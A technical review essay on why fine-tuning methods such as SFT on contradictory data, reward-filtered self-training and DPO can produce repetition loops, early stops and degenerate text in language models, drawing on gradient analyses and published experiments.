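If 30% of the training examples stop after one sentence, greedy decoding can make the model stop there every time. The 70% that continue won't all continue with the same word. If they split evenly among five openings, such as "This" and "Because", each opening has a probability of only 0.14, so the end token, at 0.3, is the most probable single token. Sampling would reveal the problem, because the model would then stop there only 30% of the time. The same arithmetic explains the restated facts in Pipis and colleagues' account of loops, where the model chooses one easy option over a likelier outcome whose probability is divided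 among many.

### When a mixture can still break the text

The discussion so far assumes that the model fits the data perfectly and chooses a year only once. A long answer may mention the year several times. If the training examples are short and mention it only once, they don't teach the model to repeat the year it has already given. At worst, the model would choose independently at each mention, and with even odds between two years, four mentions would all agree only 12.5% of the time. Real answers are probably more consistent, because models tend to copy earlier words.

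A reasoning model that checks its work could switch back and forth for longer. If it derives the answer repeatedly until two derivations in a row agree, and the two answers are equally likely each time, it needs two re-checks on average. The chance of ten disagreements in a row is about one in a thousand. Independent choices can therefore explain some hesitation but not endless switching, which requires each answer to make the other more likely. Anthropic has described something similar, called "answer thrashing", in reinforcement learning rather than SFT.

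Fine-tuning data can also contradict what the model learned earlier. If the model learned in pretraining that the bridge opened in 1934, but the fine-tuning examples all give 1932, a short answer will contain one year or the other. A longer answer may give 1932 and then name the mayor who cut the ribbon in 1934. The text is still fluent, and only a reader who knows the facts or compares the sentences will notice the error.

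Training may also never settle at the best fit. At $p = q$, examples with answer A and examples with answer B push the model in opposite directions, and these pushes cancel only on average. Each batch still moves the model one way or the other, and at a high learning rate it could swing towards whichever answer came last. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) provides indirect evidence that the course of training matters. Its method looks for similar inputs with contradictory labels and puts the conflicting examples into separate batches without deleting any. This raised Qwen-7B's score from 82.3% to 85.1% and Qwen-14B's from 84.5% to 87.2%. Because the examples stayed the same, so did the best possible fit, and the gain presumably came from their order. Deleting every flagged example worked less well, since many were useful.

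### Did anyone look at the text?

The experiments closest to a test of contradictory SFT data did not measure whether the generated text was degenerate. Pham and colleagues measured probabilities, and *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* measured accuracy. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples, where the incorrect ones contradicted both the correct ones and what the model already knew. Technical performance and safety dropped sharply once 10% of the examples were incorrect. *Under the Surface* (2024) compared Llama 2 models fine-tuned on clean and deliberately corrupted versions of an instruction dataset, and the corrupted version led to lower benchmark scores.

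A score can fall because the answers are wrong, degenerate, or both. These results therefore show that faulty data do harm, but not whether the harm includes loops or early stops. The mixture result predicts that most of the harm does not take these forms.

A direct test would be easy to run because Pham and colleagues have published their code and data, including a version of the biographies without the contradictions. Someone could train one model on each version, have both write long answers about the same people, and count loops and early stops. They would need about 2,300 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the loop rate from 1% to 2%. Until someone does this, the argument that loops are not a sign of contradictory SFT data rests mainly on theory.

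### How reward filtering works

Much of today's fine-tuning data consists of model-written answers that received a high reward. Models are usually trained on these answers with the ordinary SFT loss, and the reward affects only which examples the model sees.

In rejection sampling, as *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines it for mathematics, a model writes $K$ solutions to each problem and the developers keep those with a correct final answer. Best-of-$n$ selection keeps only the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. For Llama 3, Meta's team typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers per prompt and let a reward model pick the best. Two other methods change how the candidates arise or how strict the filter is:

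- STaR, a 2022 method, deals with problems that the model got wrong. According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), it adds the correct answer to the prompt and has the model improve its reasoning.
- ReST, from Google DeepMind, samples a large set of answers, then fine-tunes on it several times with a rising score threshold before sampling again.

If $a(x, y)$ is the chance that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ passes the filter, the answers that remain follow the distribution

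$$p_{\text{kept}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, a(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, a(x, y')}$$

The mixture result implies that SFT moves the model towards this distribution. Any feature that makes an answer more likely to pass the filter therefore becomes more common, whether or not the developers care about it.

### What gets through the filter

*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) describes a typical pipeline, which compares each solution's final answer with a reference and rejects any solution that doesn't end normally. The paper acknowledges that these checks don't establish that the intermediate steps are valid. A solution can restate the same equation 30 times and still pass if it then breaks out of the loop and reaches the right answer.

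A reward model scores the whole answer, but its scores may be biased. If it scores long answers higher, for example, an answer padded with restatements can beat a concise one. Best-of-$n$ selection amplifies such a bias. Suppose 2% of a model's answers have some defect, and the reward model always ranks these above clean answers. The top-ranked of 10 answers will then have the defect 18% of the time ($1 - 0.98^{10}$), and the top-ranked of 30 will have it 45% of the time. If the reward model always ranks defective answers below clean ones, the same procedure removes almost all of them.

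Dropping unfinished answers from the training data can make a model's answers shorter. Suppose a model solves a problem by a short method in 60% of attempts and by a long one in 40%, and half of the long attempts reach the length limit. Dropping those leaves 60 short solutions and 20 long ones from every 100 attempts, so the long method's share falls from 40% to 25%. If the model learns this distribution and the developers repeat the process, the share falls to 14%. Later models may then answer hard problems too briefly, even though every example they were trained on was complete.

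But this rule also removes loops. In De Negri and colleagues' data, every degenerate answer ran to the length limit, so a filter that dropped cut-off answers would have removed them all. The loops that remain in the training data are those that ended early enough for the model to finish its answer.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, drew on several data sources, including OpenThoughts3, a public set of reasoning traces (the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer). QwQ-32B had produced these traces with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. To lose fewer long answers, the team had the same model redo the unfinished traces with a limit of 32,000 and discarded only those that were still incomplete. Even so, a format check for truncated and empty answers removed 3.2% of the 1.2 million regenerated examples.

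### How a small defect grows

When developers filter a model's answers, train on them and start again with the new model, the effects of the filter multiply. If defective answers pass $r$ times as often as clean ones, each round multiplies the odds of a defect by $r$:

$$\frac{d_n}{1-d_n} = r^n \, \frac{d_0}{1-d_0}$$

Here $d_n$ is the share of defective answers after $n$ rounds. In the invented figures below, 2% of answers are defective at the start, and each new model exactly reproduces its training data.

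| Rounds of filtering and training | Defective answers pass twice as often | They pass equally often | They pass half as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 2% | 0.25% |
| 6 | 57% | 2% | 0.03% |

A correctness filter can increase the share of answers with a defect even if it doesn't test for that defect. If 25% of clean answers are correct and 50% of answers with heavy restatement are correct, perhaps because restating helps the model keep track, the filter gives $r = 2$. Adding data from other sources slows the defect's growth. If half of each training set is clean text that the model did not write, the 3.9% share after the first round becomes just under 2%, which cancels the filter's effect.

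Real models don't reproduce their data exactly. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), a model's entropy fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117, over four rounds of training on unfiltered samples of its own text. In theory, the model should on average have stayed the same, because the distribution that best fits those samples is its own. Each round made two passes over the data and used nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. With a single pass and unrestricted sampling, entropy stayed flat (0.292 at the start and 0.296 after four rounds). Most of the drop came from the repeated pass and the rest from the sampling method.

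The usual way of training therefore also concentrates the model on its most probable tokens, an effect the table leaves out. This may remove a defect that is unlikely on every prompt. A defect that is rare overall but almost certain on a few prompts will survive, and may become fixed on those prompts. Falling entropy could also make loops more common, as lowering the temperature does.

### Repeated self-training in practice

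Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) in six rounds, each with new samples written by its latest models. In the early rounds, the team found too many emojis and exclamation marks in the data and an overly apologetic tone, so it removed or modified some examples and limited the share with phrases such as "I'm sorry". These habits are not degenerate outputs, but repetition loops could spread the same way. The team also tried a very strict filter for code, which initially lowered benchmark scores because it mostly removed the hardest prompts. Training the largest model on its own code did not help, and could even make the model worse, until the team began running the code and using the results to correct it.

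In a later experiment, described in *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) had a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model continue 4,200 passages from Wikipedia. They kept 2,100 continuations that passed a quality filter, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, and used that copy to write the next set. After three rounds, the share of distinct four-word sequences had fallen from 0.98 to 0.15, and every sample contained the same phrase. The experiment used neither contradictory targets nor a reward model.

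The cause was a line in the script that fixed the random seed, a number that determines the random draws in sampling. Every text in the batch therefore received the same draws at the same positions, and some words were sampled in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning raised the probability of those words, and in the next round the same draws tended to select them again. When Liu and Han changed the seed in each round, the share of distinct sequences ended at about 0.95. When they gave every text its own seed, it stayed above 0.99.

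Giving each text its own seed afterwards did not undo the damage, and the model from the third round still wrote the dominant phrase in 46% of its texts. Published work may contain the same mistake. Liu and Han found a peer-reviewed project that used a shared seed, and in one round of its released data, three quarters of the texts occurred between 54 and 60 times each.

With separate seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested changed only slowly, but the other three became incoherent within three rounds. Granite-3.3-2B wrote disconnected words after the second round, and after the third, 93% of its samples contained long runs of symbols. Two Qwen models drifted into word lists and switched languages. Liu and Han did not establish why this happened or whether a different training recipe would have prevented it. The broken texts all differed from one another, so counting distinct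 sequences did not reveal any of the three failures, and an alarm based only on repetition would not have gone off.

Other work on repeated self-training has found less severe losses. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that biases from selecting and sampling text tend to grow with each round. *No Model Required* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which variety in sentence structure declined fastest. It proposes filtering each round's data by how predictable the text is, estimated from the text alone. In a controlled test of repeated fine-tuning, this worked better than filtering by a model's own token probabilities.

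### Loops in distilled reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models now often search their training data for repetition. The Olmo team's filter removes traces in which a sentence or paragraph occurs at least 10 times or a phrase at least 50 times. *JT-DA* (2025), a paper on models that analyse tables, sets the maximum at 20 repeats. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) describes using another language model to check whether each trace from DeepSeek-R1 was complete and relevant. This check removed only a few traces.

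Severe repetition is rare in these data. The Olmo team found it in about 0.1% of QwQ's responses, some of which had a correct answer. In most of the team's datasets, the repetition filter removed less than 0.01% of examples, perhaps because the earlier check for unfinished answers had already removed most of the loops. Still, 0.1% may be enough to matter, since the same proportion of looping examples made loops self-reinforcing in Pipis and colleagues' path-finding puzzle. Those examples only looped, however, whereas a filtered trace with a correct answer also shows the model getting out of the loop.

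Direct copying can't easily explain how much distilled models loop. QwQ-32B has a loop rate of 4%, while its student OpenThinker3-1.5B has a rate of 30%. Under the formula for growing defects, a filter could produce that increase in one round only if looping traces passed about ten times as often as others. A filter that checks for correct answers would more likely pass them less often.

The training data may have contributed to the gap between student and teacher in another way. OpenThinker3 was trained on OpenThoughts3, a dataset in which the Olmo team found unfinished traces. These traces give the student examples of long reasoning that never reaches an ending, and some may have been cut off in the middle of a loop. Comparing students trained on the original traces with students trained on the regenerated ones would show how much of the gap, if any, comes from the unfinished ones.

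Students also seem to inherit habits that make loops more likely. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's traces often switch to a new idea before developing the last one far, and that students learn this habit and get stuck in redundant branches. As in the path-finding puzzle, a weaker student may learn to restart without learning to find the right step. This would help explain why Duan and colleagues found loops of statements mainly in reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues likewise suggest that how much a model loops depends on how much restating and backtracking its training data contain.

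If so, the remedy is to choose traces by their reasoning as well as their answers. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* proposes removing the traces that branch most often. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) compares several ways of shortening traces, including one that deletes any step too similar to one of the previous five. The paper's own method, which trains on segments of the traces, scored higher than all of them, but higher scores don't show that the models looped less.

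Pipis and colleagues measured loops after changing the data, though only in their puzzle. In the version where all five paths were acceptable choices, they changed the training examples so that the probability of returning to a path already tried was 0.1 lower. Under greedy decoding, a model trained on these examples never repeated a path and solved every puzzle, up from 44% before the change.

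## Do opposing pressures in DPO cause repetition and sudden stops?

Meta's Llama 3 team ran DPO after SFT in each round of fine-tuning. Its preference pairs came from human annotators, and the answers averaged about 280 tokens. The team used only pairs in which the annotator clearly preferred one answer and discarded pairs of similar answers.

Llama 3's chat template includes header tokens, which identify the sender and recipient of a message, and termination tokens, which serve as end tokens. When these tokens counted towards the DPO loss, the repeated endings appeared, as did the abrupt stops, in which a model emitted a termination token too suddenly. The team hypothesized that this was due to "a conflicting learning objective", in which the loss has to raise and lower the tokens' probability at once because they occur in both the chosen and the rejected answer.

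It then changed the loss in two ways. It masked the header and termination tokens in both answers, so that they no longer affected the DPO loss, and it added the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer with a weight of 0.2:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO, masked}} + 0.2\, L_{\text{SFT}}(y^+)$$

The added term was meant to preserve formatting and keep the chosen answer from losing probability. Meta published no comparison of runs with and without each change, and no count of loops or early stops. So even if both faults disappeared, either change could have been responsible. For example, if the added term still includes the termination tokens, it trains the model directly to end its answers, which might be enough without the mask.

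### Shared openings cancel out

The gradient of the DPO loss shows how much of the hypothesis can be right. For one pair, it is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\, \big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the margin, which measures how much the chosen answer's log-probability has gained on the rejected answer's, relative to the reference model, in natural-log units (nats). The factor in front of the bracket sets the step size and shrinks as the margin grows. Inside the bracket, each token of the chosen answer adds a term and each token of the rejected answer subtracts one.

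*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits this bracket at the first token where the two answers differ. Before that point, both answers have the same tokens following the same text, so their terms cancel exactly. Suppose the chosen answer is "The bridge opened in 1932." and the rejected one is "The bridge opened in 1934." If the last digit is a separate token, everything through "193" drops out of the gradient.

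DPO's upward and downward pushes on the probability of a shared opening cancel out. This can't destabilise the model, but as Fodeh and colleagues point out, it also means that DPO gives no direct help if the model is unsure of a correct token in the opening. The token's probability may still drift, because the rest of the pair changes parameters that the model uses for every prediction.

A header that opens both answers therefore cancels out of the DPO loss whether or not the trainer masks it. Masking matters only for tokens after the answers diverge. These include headers in the middle of a reply, which Llama 3 needs when it uses tools, and almost every termination token. Of the tokens that the Llama team masked, the termination token is the most likely cause of the repetition and sudden stops.

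### The end token doesn't cancel

In the bridge example, both answers have a full stop and an end token after the year, but the text before these tokens differs. Their gradients are therefore similar but not identical, and the difference between them changes the model.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what such a remainder does. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. After one small training step,

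$$\Delta \log p(y^+) \approx C\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-\big), \qquad \Delta \log p(y^-) \approx C\,\big(g^+ \cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size. The change in each answer depends on the other's gradient, an effect that they call gradient entanglement. If $g^+$ has length 1, $g^-$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the chosen answer changes by $-0.6C$ and the rejected one by $-2.4C$. Both become less probable, yet the margin grows by $1.8C$, so the loss still falls. With the lengths reversed, both become more probable.

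They then applied this to a simplified model and two answers that differ in one token in the middle. The probabilities of the tokens before the edit don't change, and the edited token becomes more probable in the chosen answer. The identical tokens after the edit become less probable in the chosen answer if the model was more confident of them there than in the rejected answer.

The same formula can be applied to the end token. Let $a$ be its probability at the end of the chosen answer and $b$ its probability at the end of the rejected one. If the only options are to stop or to go on, the change at the end of the chosen answer is proportional to

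$$2\,(1-a)(b-a)$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.7$, the push on the end token is $-0.04$. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.9$, it is $+0.12$, and when the two are equal it is zero. In the same units, the edited token gains about 1 if its two versions start out equally probable. The pushes on the end token are small, but they can add up because nearly every pair ends with the same token, while the edits differ from pair to pair. In the first case the push can also grow, because the end token's probability falls faster after the rejected answer than after the chosen one, which widens the gap that causes the fall.

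This would explain both of the Llama team's symptoms. If the chosen answers in a dataset usually have the more predictable endings, the end token loses probability and the model keeps writing past the end of its answer, where it can easily fall into a self-reinforcing loop of its last sentence. If the rejected answers usually have the more predictable endings, the end token gains probability, and answers would stop suddenly if that gain spread to positions in the middle of a sentence. Yuan and colleagues didn't study the end token, so this extends their result, and it assumes that a change in one context carries over fully to the other. But $a$ and $b$ are easy to measure on the preference data before training, and their difference would predict which symptom to expect.

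In a small experiment, Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train the smallest GPT-2 model to label the sentiment of short messages. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer gained probability. When both answers continued with "sentiment", it lost some probability, and when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement", it lost more. The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of some identical tokens were almost parallel. The chosen answer lost probability in the two longer versions even though the theory's formal condition for a loss wasn't met. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the theory's approximation, which holds only for small steps.

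The experiment tracked probabilities, not generated text, and a model can still write well when the chosen answer loses probability. Results from Fodeh and colleagues suggest that shared tokens after an edit are not enough to break a model's output. Their models extract information from text and write it as structured records with many brackets and field names. Only 13% to 20% of the tokens determine whether a record is correct, and the chosen and rejected records often differ in just a few of them. They compared DPO with SFT on a set of patient messages, using three scores for each of six models. A record that looped or stopped early would usually score very badly, but the largest drop with DPO was 5.1 points out of 100, and several scores rose. A related loss, IPO, took one of the models from 84 points to 9 on the same task, so the scores could show a collapse.

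### Contradictory labels hold DPO back

The phrase "conflicting learning objective" could also describe annotators who disagree about which answer is better. That is a different problem, with nearly the opposite effect. Suppose a dataset contains the same pair of answers many times, and a share $p$ of the labels prefer answer A while the rest prefer B. If $m$ is A's margin over B, the average DPO loss is

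$$L(m) = -p \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

This has the same form as the SFT loss for a question with two contradictory answers, and its minimum is where $\sigma(\beta m) = p$. Solving for the margin gives

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table shows the result for $\beta = 0.1$, the value that the Llama team used.

| Share of labels that prefer A | Best margin (nats) | Change in the odds of A over B |
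|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | none |
| 60% | 4.1 | 58 times higher |
| 75% | 11 | 59,000 times higher |
| 90% | 22 | 3.5 billion times higher |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

When the labels are split evenly between responses A and B, the unchanged model already minimizes the DPO loss. At a margin of zero, the gradient for "A is better" is the exact opposite of the gradient for "B is better", so the two cancel on average at every token, including the end token, leaving only some random variation between steps. When all the labels agree, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so the model keeps changing until training ends or the step size becomes too small. Contradictory labels therefore limit how far DPO moves the model, which leaves less room for overtraining than consistent labels do.

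Contradictory labels also limit how far the loss can fall. If the labels are evenly split, it can't fall below 0.69, its starting value, and if 10% are reversed, it can't fall below 0.33. When labels are badly contradictory, the loss should hardly improve and the model should behave much as it did before, so there is no reason to expect loops. This holds strictly only for repeated pairs. Most real datasets contain each pair once, and a model may memorise a wrong label as readily as a right one. Contradictory labels then restrain the model only to the extent that it treats similar pairs alike.

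Wrong labels are common in practice. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a reward model on their own preference data and found that many of the pairs where it scored the rejected answer higher were labelling errors. A 7-billion-parameter model that they trained with DPO on about 200,000 of their pairs still beat its SFT version in 57% of comparisons, but it got worse at some types of task.

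The Llama team's choice of pairs also makes contradictory labels an unlikely cause of the repetition and sudden stops. The team used only pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and annotators are less likely to contradict each other on those. If the opposing pressures come from how the loss treats tokens that appear in both answers, correcting the labels won't remove them.

### An experiment that measured repetition

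Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, came closest to testing the Llama team's explanation on generated text. They trained a Chinese-language model to play the therapist in practice conversations with autistic children. After SFT, the model often went along with a child's mistake or followed the child off topic, so they used DPO to correct this.

To make the preference pairs, they took a reply from the model and had GPT-4.1 reverse whether it went along with the child, changing as little else as possible. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912. They then ran DPO for three passes over the pairs with $\beta = 0.08$, starting from a Qwen2.5-7B model that had already been through SFT on about 8,000 dialogues.

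On 182 test dialogues, the share of replies that didn't give in to the child rose from 58% to 87%. But the repetition rate, measured on runs of four tokens, rose from 0.98% to 4.13%. The average reply grew from 9.5 tokens to 17.8, and the number of replies with at least 30 tokens rose from 4 to 19. In one example, when a child said that excavators have wings, the DPO model corrected the mistake, then repeatedly asked what type of machine it was.

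After DPO, the model was worse at stopping. When Lai and colleagues gave it a complete reference reply, it assigned the end token a much lower probability than it had after SFT. The probability stayed lower as the model continued greedily for another 16 tokens. This fits the tail repetition that the Llama team saw.

The paper's method, TD-DPO, gives each token in the rejected reply a weight of 0.5 if it also occurs in the chosen reply and 2 if it doesn't. With these weights, repetition fell to 0.33%, the end token's probability returned to about its SFT level, and 92% of replies didn't give in to the child.

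The appendices describe several variants that help distinguish the possible causes. The table gives the weight of the shared tokens in each reply and the resulting repetition rate on the 182 test dialogues and on a separate test set of ordinary therapy dialogues.

| Training | Shared tokens in chosen reply | Shared tokens in rejected reply | Repetition, test dialogues | Repetition, ordinary dialogues |
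|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 0.98% | 0.58% |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 4.13% | 4.34% |
| Half weight in both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41% | 1.87% |
| Masked in both | 0 | 0 | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Half weight in chosen only | 0.5 | 1 | 5.28% | 2.94% |
| Half weight in rejected only (TD-DPO) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33% | 0.94% |

Reducing the weight of the shared tokens equally in both replies weakens the opposing pressures but keeps them balanced. Repetition fell on both test sets as the weight went from 1 to 0.5, and again from 0.5 to 0. This is the best evidence so far for the Llama team's explanation, although the half-weight variants also doubled the weight of the edited tokens, so the shared tokens were not the only thing that changed.

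Lai and colleagues present the masked version, which zeroes the shared tokens, as a failure. It repeated itself slightly more than TD-DPO, which makes better use of those tokens, and fewer of its replies (88%) avoided giving in to the child. They conclude that shared tokens serve as anchors that keep the model stable. Compared with ordinary DPO, however, masking removed about nine tenths of the repetition on the test dialogues without any loss of success at the task (88% against 87%).

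The results of the one-sided variants are harder to explain by a simple conflict. If the opposition were the whole problem, halving the weight in either reply should help about equally. But halving it in the rejected reply removed most of the repetition on both test sets, while halving it in the chosen reply helped much less on one and not at all on the other.

The likely reason is that unequal weights leave a net push. When a shared opening has a weight of 1 in the chosen reply and 0.5 in the rejected one, half of the upward push remains, which acts like a little SFT on good text. With the weights reversed, half of the downward push remains, and the model learns to avoid good text. TD-DPO therefore resembles both the Llama team's mask and its added SFT term. This also suggests that the damage comes mainly from pushing down ordinary text in the rejected answer, and that enough upward pressure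 can offset it.

### Other explanations for the same result

SimPO, another method in the comparison, also contrasts a chosen reply with a rejected one, but its repetition rate on the test dialogues was only 0.36%. It has no reference model, and it divides each reply's log-probability by the reply's length. It doesn't mask or down-weight the tokens the two replies share, so a contrast between similar replies can't be enough to cause loops. SimPO changed the model's behaviour less than DPO did, with 77% of replies not giving in to the child, and this may explain part of its lower repetition rate. It can't explain all of it, because TD-DPO changed the behaviour more than DPO did and produced less repetition.

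The difference between SimPO and DPO suggests length as another possible cause. In the training pairs, the chosen replies averaged 16.3 characters and the rejected ones 12.8. DPO lowers the probability of stopping where a short rejected reply ends, so many such pairs could teach a model to keep going. The model would then be over-learning a consistent preference for longer replies, rather than responding to conflicting pressures. SimPO divides each reply's log-probability by its length, which weakens this incentive and would explain its result.

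Lai and colleagues also made a set of pairs without asking GPT-4.1 to keep its changes small, which allows a rough check of both explanations. The replies in these pairs had less text in common, with an average similarity of 22% instead of 37%. If shared tokens caused the repetition, DPO should have repeated itself less on these pairs, but its repetition rate was slightly higher, at 4.57%. The length gap also grew, from 3.5 characters to 7.6, which is consistent with the length explanation. OTPO, another method in the comparison, gives more weight to the parts of the two replies that are similar in meaning. Its repetition rate fell from 1.93% on the closely edited pairs to 0.59% on the loosely edited ones, as the shared-token explanation predicts.

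Both explanations involve the end token, so masking it blocks both and can't show which is right. Testing preference pairs with responses of equal length would separate them. If DPO still lowered the end token's probability on such pairs, and masking only that token restored it, that would be much stronger evidence for the Llama team's explanation.

The comparison also includes two methods that, like the Llama team's, add a likelihood term for the chosen reply. Without a mask, CPO had a repetition rate of 0.26% and ORPO had one of 0.50%. Both methods also drop the reference model, so the added term is not their only difference from DPO. But Yuan and colleagues show that such a term makes it easier for the chosen reply to gain probability, however much the two replies overlap. The added term may therefore have helped Llama 3 as much as the mask did.

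The repetition rates in the table all come from one base model and one narrow task with very short replies. They also don't help explain the sudden stops reported for Llama, because DPO made the replies longer and none of the measurements was designed to detect sudden stops. The explanation for sudden stops still rests on the gradient and Meta's brief description. A developer who sees sudden stops after DPO could measure the end token's probability mid-sentence before and after training, then repeat a short run with only the end token masked.

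### DPO as a cure for loops

DPO can also reduce repetition if the preference pairs target it. Kutalev and Markoff searched an archive of their models' answers for any that contained a passage of more than 20 characters occurring at least seven times, one of more than 100 characters occurring at least twice in a row, or a "cycle" that went on until the model ran out of context. They used each such answer as the rejected answer in a pair and a clean answer to the same request as the chosen one. Of about 40,000 pairs, they kept those in which the model being trained could plausibly have written both answers, judging by the probability it gave them. That left about 7,000 pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6,000 for one with 29 billion.

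They tested the models on requests that tended to provoke loops:

| Model | Cycles before DPO | Cycles after | Other repetition before DPO | Other repetition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.19% | 0.42% | 11.7% | 3.55% |
| 29 billion parameters | 9.41% | 2.42% | 20.43% | 8.71% |

In the smaller model, cycles and other repetition both fell by at least two-thirds. In the larger model, cycles fell by almost three-quarters and other repetition by a little more than half.

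Unlike the therapy dialogues, these pairs don't put opposing pressures on the end token. Only the chosen answer contains one, because the cycle in the rejected answer runs until the context is full. The loss also lowers the probability of the repeated text, which is what the developers want to remove. The result is therefore compatible with the Llama team's explanation, but it rules out the broader idea that DPO's contrast between answers causes loops regardless of what the answers contain.

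## Can DPO break a model's text without any contradiction?

Consistent labels don't limit how far DPO can widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and the gap can grow even while both answers become less likely. In this invented example, two models start from the same point and train on one pair with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
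| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Model A | 0.198 | 0.00198 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Both models end up giving the chosen answer 100 times the probability of the rejected one, so they have the same loss. Model A has learned what the developers wanted. Model B gives 99% of its probability to answers outside the pair, and the loss doesn't depend on whether those are good answers or gibberish.

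Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assume that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust the probability of each answer separately. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected answers' probabilities approach zero, provided that each chosen answer keeps some probability, however tiny. A model that almost never writes any of the chosen answers can therefore be an optimal solution, and a larger $\beta$ only slows the approach to it. Real models can't adjust each answer separately, but Fisch and colleagues argue that the assumption is a reasonable approximation because most datasets have only one or a few labels per pair and a model has far more parameters than there are pairs.

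A single consistent preference pair can be enough. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, imitated token-by-token writing with a small branching game with three choices at each step. They trained a small network on the preferred path with SFT, then ran DPO on one pair of paths. The network ended up giving substantial probability to paths outside the pair. The same happened with IPO and SLiC, two related losses.

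### Where the lost probability goes

A language model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. Training against one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows one large step (a learning rate of 1, applied directly to the scores) against a token that already had a low probability.

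| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 60% | 69% |
| Second | 25% | 20% |
| Third | 14% | 10% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The top token's probability rose by nine percentage points, but at most one of those points could have come from the rejected token, which started at only 1%. The rest came from tokens that the training example didn't involve.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. For a model that makes a single prediction, they prove that the rejected token loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens gains it. They also describe two trends. The less likely tokens usually lose probability too, and the effect is stronger if the rejected token was unlikely to begin with. Rejected tokens are often unlikely when the preference pairs are off-policy, meaning that people or other models wrote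 them.

They then trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs. During DPO, none of the kinds of answer they tracked became more likely, including the chosen answers and rephrasings of them. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen answer. The log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

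Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration makes repeated phrases more likely, and they cite *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. But that paper studied GPT-2, which had no preference training, and the probability of top tokens along an existing answer doesn't measure how often generated text loops. The link is still plausible, because once a model has repeated a sentence, another copy is often the most likely continuation, and squeezing would make that copy even more likely.

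A second result from Fisch and colleagues predicts repetition more directly, though for a much simpler model. The model draws each word independently, regardless of position, and starts with all words equally likely. Suppose it knows only six words, the chosen answer is "the bridge opened in 1932" and the rejected one is "the bridge opened in 1934". The four shared words cancel, so DPO can only raise the score of "1932" and lower the score of "1934". Once each score has moved by 2, the probability of the chosen answer has fallen from 1 in 7,776 to about 1 in 27,500, while the probability of "1932 1932 1932 1932 1932" has risen from 1 in 7,776 to about 1 in 9.

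In such a model, DPO moves probability towards sequences made only of the words that most distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one, and the chosen answer's own probability falls fastest when the two answers are very similar. A real language model uses context and has learned that text rarely has one year directly after another, so this extreme form of repetition is unlikely.

The probability can also move to a fluent answer with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability while the loss also falls. They trained three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" became much more likely.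 When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

Their explanation assumes very small training steps and treats the model's internal representations as freely adjustable. DPO then moves the model along the difference between the vectors for the chosen and rejected tokens. If the two tokens have similar meanings, much of what their vectors share cancels, and the remainder may point towards an unrelated word or an opposite one.

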